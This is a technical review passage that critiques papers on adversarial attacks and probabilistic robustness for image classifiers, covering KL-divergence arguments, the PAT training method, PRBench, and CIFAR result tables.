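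In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before declining. Tava measured diversity across all valid attacks, including failed ones, so part of the later decline may come from abandoning attacks that never worked. The result is only analogous to raising c and does not test it.

Selection removes variety more directly. Best-of-M selection returns one image per pair, so there is no variety within the pair to measure, and repeating the whole procedure doesn't restore it. In the Gaussian example with c = 5, successful samples have a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for the aggressive choice from ten draws and 0.43 for the aggressive choice from 100.

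### Diversity at a fixed success rate

Because raising the strength can increase success while reducing variety, a diversity score means little without the success rate at which it was measured. The two can also be combined into one score. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score to include a quality score for each item, most simply by multiplying the average quality by the Vendi score. With success as the quality, a method with a 30% success rate and a Vendi score of 8 gets 2.4, and one with a 90% success rate and a Vendi score of 3 gets 2.7. The ranking of methods then depends on how one weighs success against variety.

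It would be clearer to hold the success rate fixed:

1. Adjust each method's guidance strength until its per-draw success rate over the same pairs is, say, 50%.
2. For each pair, draw until there are 30 successes or a limit on draws runs out, and keep the successes without ranking them.
3. Compute the Vendi score of the 30 images, with the same embedding and similarity function for every method, and their coverage of the pooled successes.
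4. Average over the pairs on which every method reached 30, and report how many pairs dropped out.

Every pair needs the same number of images, here 30, because the Vendi score can't exceed the number of samples. Reporting two more scores would make the result easier to interpret. The score of 30 unguided draws from p_dis shows how much variety the distance distribution offers without guidance, and the score of 30 noisy copies of one success shows how much of the measured variety is only noise. Repeating the procedure at success rates of 25% and 75% would show whether the ranking of the methods changes, as it can when the number of draws changes.

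## Divergence between the two factors and robustness as a probability

With one draw per pair, the concept attack succeeded about three times as often as the single-photograph version. In their 2025 paper on concepts, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because a concept's distance distribution lies closer to the victim distribution than a single photograph's does, and so overlaps it more. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for defence, training a classifier to push the two distributions apart. Both papers express closeness as a KL divergence, but the quantity they estimate or train on differs from the overlap they describe.

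### Spreading out the distance distribution

The first theorem of the concept paper assumes a distance distribution of the form

p_dis(x) = exp(−β·D(x, μ)) / Z(β)

where μ is the centre, D is a distance and a smaller β means a wider spread. For a given classifier and target, the divergence of p_dis from p_vic is

KL(p_vic ‖ p_dis) = β·E_vic[D] + log Z(β) + a term without β

Here E_vic[D] and E_dis[D] are the average distances from the centre under p_vic and p_dis. The derivative of log Z(β) is −E_dis[D], so the derivative of the divergence with respect to β is E_vic[D] − E_dis[D]. This is positive when samples from p_vic lie farther from the centre on average than samples from p_dis, and lowering β, which spreads p_dis out, then reduces the divergence. Zhang and colleagues argue that this condition always holds in an attack, because otherwise p_dis would not be concentrated around the original.

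The proof is correct, and it also shows that widening p_dis reduces the divergence only up to a point. For example, let p_vic be N(6, 1) and p_dis be N(0, s²) on a line. The divergence falls from 18 at s = 1 to 4.8 at s = 2, and reaches its minimum of 1.8 at s = 6.1, where the average squared distance from 0 is the same under both distributions. It then rises to 2.0 at s = 10.

The theorem compares distributions that have the same centre and the same distance. Fine-tuning a diffusion model on 30 pictures instead of one changes the learned distance, so the theorem supports the comparison between a concept and a photograph only by analogy.

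### Comparing two distance distributions

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues turned to the opposite direction, KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic). Since log p_vic(x) = −c·f(x) − log Z_vic, this divergence is

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = E_dis[ log p_dis + c·f ] + log Z_vic

Nobody can compute Z_vic for images, but it depends only on the classifier, the target and c. It is therefore the same for any two distance distributions p_1 and p_2, and it cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other:

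Δ = E_1[ log p_1 + c·f ] − E_2[ log p_2 + c·f ]

If p_1 is the concept's distribution and p_2 is the single photograph's, a negative Δ means that the concept's distribution diverges less from p_vic.

Zhang and colleagues estimated Δ for each of their 26 objects and 30 target classes. They generated images from both models with the same starting noise, so that part of the random variation cancels. A diffusion model doesn't give log p(x) exactly, so they used the usual lower bound on it. They also subtracted each image's log-likelihood under the pretrained model, which they took to measure the low-level detail that both distributions share.

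The average estimate was negative for every object, ranging from about −219 to −12,402. For 4 of the 26 objects, the reported spread was larger than the absolute value of the average. If the spreads are standard deviations and the estimates are roughly normally distributed, between 24% and 45% of the individual estimates for each of those four objects were positive.

### What the estimates can show

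The theorem and the estimates concern opposite directions of the KL divergence, so a negative Δ does not test the theorem. Spreading out p_dis can lower the divergence in one direction and raise it in the other. In the example above, increasing s from 1 to 2 lowers KL(p_vic ‖ p_dis) from 18 to 4.8 but raises KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) from 18 to 18.8.

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) also falls when p_dis merely becomes broader, because it contains the negative entropy −H(p_dis). If a classifier gives every image the same probabilities, its p_vic is uniform over the pixel box, so a broader p_dis always has a lower divergence from it. Yet no attack can change this classifier's answer.

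This effect probably accounts for most of the reported numbers. At c = 30, the strength used in the attacks, an average loss lower by 10 would contribute only −300 to Δ, but 23 of the 26 averages lie below −2,000, so the rest must come from the likelihoods. The number of poses cannot explain it either, because a model that reproduced 30 pictures as sharply as another reproduced one would have only log 30 = 3.4 more entropy. Small variations spread over many pixels add much more. If each of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 colour image varied 1% more widely, the entropy would rise by about 1,960.

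The likelihood correction then changes what the estimate measures. If both distributions had the same average log-likelihood under the pretrained model p_pre, as Zhang and colleagues assume, subtracting it would leave Δ unchanged. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail and describe the extra terms as a correction for such mismatches. When it fails, the corrected quantity is

KL(p_1 ‖ p_pre) − KL(p_2 ‖ p_pre) + c·(E_1[f] − E_2[f])

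The first two terms compare how far each fine-tuned model has moved from the pretrained one. A model fine-tuned on a single photograph has probably moved farther than one fine-tuned on 30 varied pictures, so the result would tend to be negative even at c = 0, with no classifier involved.

The corrected quantity is a sensible comparison of how far the two distributions lie from an adversarial distribution that has the pretrained model as its distance factor. For photographs, this may be a better reference than p_vic, whose samples are mostly static at moderate c. The classifier's contribution is the last term, c·(E_1[f] − E_2[f]), which requires no likelihoods. Reporting this term separately would show whether images of the concept are closer to fooling the classifier before any guidance. Without that result, the success rates are better evidence for the concept attack than the divergences.

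### Robustness as a probability

The share of unguided draws that fool a classifier is also a measure of the classifier. Webb and colleagues defined the probability of a violation as

I = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ), with X drawn from a stated distribution

where s is the best wrong logit minus the correct one. Zhang and colleagues (2026) take p_dis as the stated distribution and call PR = 1 − I the probabilistic robustness of the classifier around that image. A rejection sampler that draws from p_dis and keeps the misclassified images accepts a share I of its draws, so probabilistic robustness is one minus the acceptance rate. In the Gaussian example, where 0.135% of draws succeed, it is 99.865%.

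For a targeted attack, the sampler keeps only the draws that the model assigns to one chosen wrong class. Leaving ties aside, the acceptance rates of all the wrong classes add up to I. For example, if a ten-class digit classifier had an acceptance rate of 0.1% for each of the nine wrong classes, I would be 0.9% and the probabilistic robustness would be 99.1%. When I is tiny, multilevel splitting estimates it with far fewer draws than plain sampling.

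Webb and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring a probability to a yes-or-no verdict. A large network in a self-driving car will almost certainly have some counterexample, so a verdict of "not robust" is little help in deciding whether the network is safe enough to use. Some risk is also acceptable in most applications, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold.

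They also used the measure to track a digit classifier during training with a certified defence that gradually raised the permitted change per pixel to 0.1. Violations on 50 test images became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. Training against small perturbations can thus make a classifier less robust to larger ones, which a certificate at 0.1 would not reveal.

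Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use almost the same name for a different probability. They require the network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it receives in use, whereas Webb and colleagues measure the probability over perturbations around one given input. Averaging the per-input probability over a test set combines the two. This average can hide a minority of images with low robustness, so some researchers also report the share of images whose probabilistic robustness exceeds a threshold such as 99%.

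### A bound on the failure rate

The 2026 method, Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), starts from the untargeted adversarial distribution. Here f is the cross-entropy of the correct class, p_vic is proportional to exp(+c2·f), and p_dis is a Gaussian around the original image. Zhang and colleagues want to increase KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic), so that few images are both close to the original and misclassified. Their theorem gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness:

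PR ≥ 1 − ( log Z_vic − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ) / γ*

γ* is the smallest value of c2·f on any misclassified image. Expanding the divergence makes the bound much simpler, because

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = −H(p_dis) + log Z_vic − c2·E_dis[f]

so the expression in the large brackets is just c2·E_dis[f]. Writing a for the smallest cross-entropy that a misclassified image can have, γ* equals c2·a, and c2 cancels as well. What remains is

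failure rate under p_dis ≤ E_dis[f] / a

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. If a share I of the draws are misclassified and each has a loss of at least a, the average loss is at least a·I.

On a misclassified image, some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and a ≥ log 2 ≈ 0.69. The theorem's assumption that γ* is positive therefore always holds. If the average loss on noisy images is 0.2, the bound limits the failure rate to 29%. Once the average loss exceeds a, the bound gives no information.

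Zhang and colleagues maximise KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) − log Z_vic, which equals −H(p_dis) − c2·E_dis[f]. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier, so maximising this expression means minimising the average loss on images drawn from p_dis. The exact method is ordinary training on noisy copies of each image.

The algebra doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of −log Z_vic as a global regulariser that stops the classifier from moving its vulnerabilities elsewhere in the pixel box. If the objective were KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) alone, a classifier could increase it by getting worse on static far from every photograph, because this raises Z_vic. Subtracting log Z_vic removes this incentive and leaves an objective that depends on the loss only where p_dis has probability.

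### Importance weights and the tilted distribution

PAT draws its training images from p_adv with Langevin updates, then uses importance weights to correct for not sampling from p_dis. Since p_adv is proportional to p_dis·exp(c2·f), the weight is proportional to exp(−c2·f). Zhang and colleagues divide each weight by the sum of the weights, which cancels the unknown constants, and prove that the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient under p_dis as the number of samples grows. With exact weights, PAT would therefore be equivalent to training on images with random noise, but would take more computation.

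The practical algorithm makes one perturbed copy of each of 256 different images, whereas the proof assumes many copies of a single image. Across images, the correct weight includes another factor, the average of exp(c2·f) over p_dis for that image, which takes too much computation to calculate. Without this factor, the weights would be very small for the images that are hardest to defend. For example, at c2 = 0.42, three samples with losses of 0.5, 2 and 6 would have weights of 61%, 33% and 6%.

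Zhang and colleagues replaced c2 in the weights with a smoothing factor β = 0.001. The three weights then become 33.4%, 33.4% and 33.2%, so the correction almost disappears.

Their appendix works out what the algorithm then trains on. With large batches and exact sampling, the gradient converges to an average over the tilted density proportional to p_dis·exp(λ·f), with λ = c2 − β = 0.419. This is almost identical to p_adv, where the factor is 0.42. The weighting of whole images barely matters either. If no loss exceeds 20, the factor for each image lies between 0.98 and 1. The loss that this gradient reduces is the entropic risk

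R_λ = (1/λ)·log E_dis[ exp(λ·f) ]

Wang and colleagues had derived the same expression for uniform noise in a ball, with 1/η in place of λ, as a smooth approximation of the worst-case loss. The entropic risk equals the average loss at λ = 0 and approaches the largest loss as λ grows. If 99% of the noisy copies of an image have a loss of 0.1 and 1% have a loss of 8, the risk is 0.18 at λ = 0, 0.66 at λ = 0.419 and 7.1 at λ = 5.

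Zhang and colleagues prove that every λ up to c2 still gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and that the bound is tightest at λ = 0. In this example, with a = 0.69, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% at λ = 0 and 95% at λ = 0.419, while the true rate is 1%. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the algorithm to beat plain noise training. If it does, the cause must be how networks learn from hard examples, which the bound does not describe.

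The appendix also treats the Langevin sampler as exact, but its noise is so weak that it is close to gradient descent from a random start. The images it produces lie near a minimum of 0.3·‖δ‖² − 0.42·f, where δ is the change to the original. At such a minimum,

δ = 0.7·∇f

The perturbation's size thus follows the size of the classifier's gradient. A gradient with an L2 length of 1 gives a perturbation of length 0.7, and the perturbations shrink as training flattens the loss. PGD moves towards its limit of 8/255 per pixel value however flat the loss becomes, and that limit allows an L2 perturbation of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR image.

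This difference probably matters more than the sampling. Jagatap and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on unweighted Langevin samples with a limit on each pixel. Its accuracy under PGD was 57.23%, slightly above the 56.8% they cite for adversarial training with early stopping, so training on samples from an adversarial distribution does not have to weaken the defence against the worst case.

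### Results on CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured probabilistic robustness with 100 random perturbations per image, at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2. The attack in the fourth column is PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each setting, the table includes the earlier method AT-PR and the competing method that was strongest at noise scale 0.2. CLP, TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that add a penalty to the loss.

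| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PR at 0.1 | PR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Normal | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| | CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| | AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.49% | 46.54% | 95.59% | 79.98% |
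| | MART | 69.87% | 46.83% | 94.93% | 81.93% |
| | AT-PR | 75.93% | 40.03% | 95.47% | 80.23% |
| | PAT | 78.26% | 31.94% | 95.98% | 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
| | TRADES | 53.56% | 26.74% | 89.07% | 56.24% |
| | AT-PR | 52.67% | 21.48% | 89.09% | 47.64% |
| | PAT | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
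| | MART | 42.61% | 24.67% | 92.03% | 66.51% |
| | AT-PR | 48.47% | 22.02% | 92.11% | 61.58% |
| | PAT | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

PAT has the highest probabilistic robustness in every setting. At scale 0.2 it leads PGD training by 2 to 13 points but the next-best method by only 0.3 to 3.5. At scale 0.1 it leads PGD training by at most 1.5 points. But it loses 13 to 15 points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues expected this trade-off because their weights reduce the influence of extreme examples. With β = 0.001, however, a sample with a loss of 10 has 99% of the weight of a sample with zero loss, so the shrinking perturbations are a more likely cause.

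Their ablation compares PAT with a version without weights, and also adds the weights to PGD training.

| PR at 0.2 | PAT without weights | PAT | PGD | PGD with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 80.62% | 77.03% | 75.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.25% | 82.19% | 79.98% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83% | 59.78% | 46.90% | 47.92% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 63.98% | 67.12% | 58.99% | 62.21% |

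The weights made no difference on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and lowered PGD's result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are essential. Weights that differ by about 1% are also unlikely to cause a gain of 3 points. Differences between training runs could be that large, and the comparison gives only one figure per setting. Adding the same weights to training with FGSM, a one-step attack, raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63% on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2 but left it at almost zero in the other three settings, which suggests how unstable training can be. Several runs per setting, with and without weights, would show whether the weights matter.

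The comparison leaves out noise training, although the theory reduces to it. PAT is also slow, taking about 7 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on an RTX 5090 graphics card. A noise training baseline would show what the 100 sampling steps per image add.

### Random noise or the worst case

The two ways of measuring robustness can disagree completely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and added uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel. Of the images it classified correctly, 97.64% of the noisy copies kept the right label. Under a strong attack of about the same size, its accuracy was zero. (The first author is Yi Zhang, not the Andi Zhang who led the concept paper and PAT. Xingyu Zhao is an author of both PRBench and PAT, so the disagreement does not run between rival camps.)

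The zero matters when there is an attacker, because someone who can follow gradients doesn't draw perturbations at random. The case for probabilistic robustness is that many systems have no adversary. Mangal and colleagues argue that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions, and that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy. If a camera is subject to sensor noise and its owner accepts one failure in every million frames, the owner needs an estimate of the failure rate.

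It is less clear what this implies for training. PRBench covers 229 networks on 7 datasets, and its main finding is that adversarial training raises probabilistic robustness as a by-product, generally by more than methods designed for the purpose. Noise training hardly improves accuracy under strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness. They also report two drawbacks of adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 83.83%. Probabilistic robustness under noise of up to 0.03 was also 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, while the gap for training with uniform noise was 4.8 points.

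AT-PR falls between the two approaches. It runs PGD from several starting points, searches around each adversarial example it finds for the largest ball containing only adversarial examples, and trains on the example with the largest ball. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes this as looking for the widest peak in the loss instead of the tallest, though the two are sometimes the same. In PRBench, AT-PR had higher clean accuracy than PGD training (86.35% against 83.83%) and slightly higher probabilistic robustness, but took about five times as long. In the PAT experiments, AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD training on all four combinations of data and network, so its advantage may depend on the training setup.

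PRBench's main finding also depends on its choice to average only over images that the network classifies correctly before any noise is added. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, and they cite a rule that such images should score zero. But PRBench's average leaves these images out instead of scoring them zero. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness does score them zero, and gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after noise. The table compares this product for a network trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on PGD examples, using PRBench's CIFAR-10 results with Gaussian noise.

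| Noise radius | PR, noise training | PR, PGD training | All images, noise training | All images, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.23% | 99.48% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| 0.08 | 92.23% | 96.68% | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.10 | 83.42% | 94.50% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 0.12 | 70.46% | 91.54% | 65.8% | 76.7% |

PGD training leads at every radius in PRBench's measure. But over all test images, noise training is well ahead at 0.03 and 0.08, and PGD training overtakes it only at 0.10. Both networks trained with perturbations of about 0.03, so the last two rows test them on noise more than three times as strong as anything in training. A user who expects noise of 0.12 could train on noise of that strength, but the table doesn't include a network trained that way.

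By the same calculation, PAT still does better than PGD training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at scale 0.2, the PAT model classifies 66.5% of all images correctly both before and after noise is added, compared with 63.2% for the PGD-trained model. PAT is therefore the better choice against random noise of that strength alone, but its 3-point gain under noise comes with a 13-point loss under attack.
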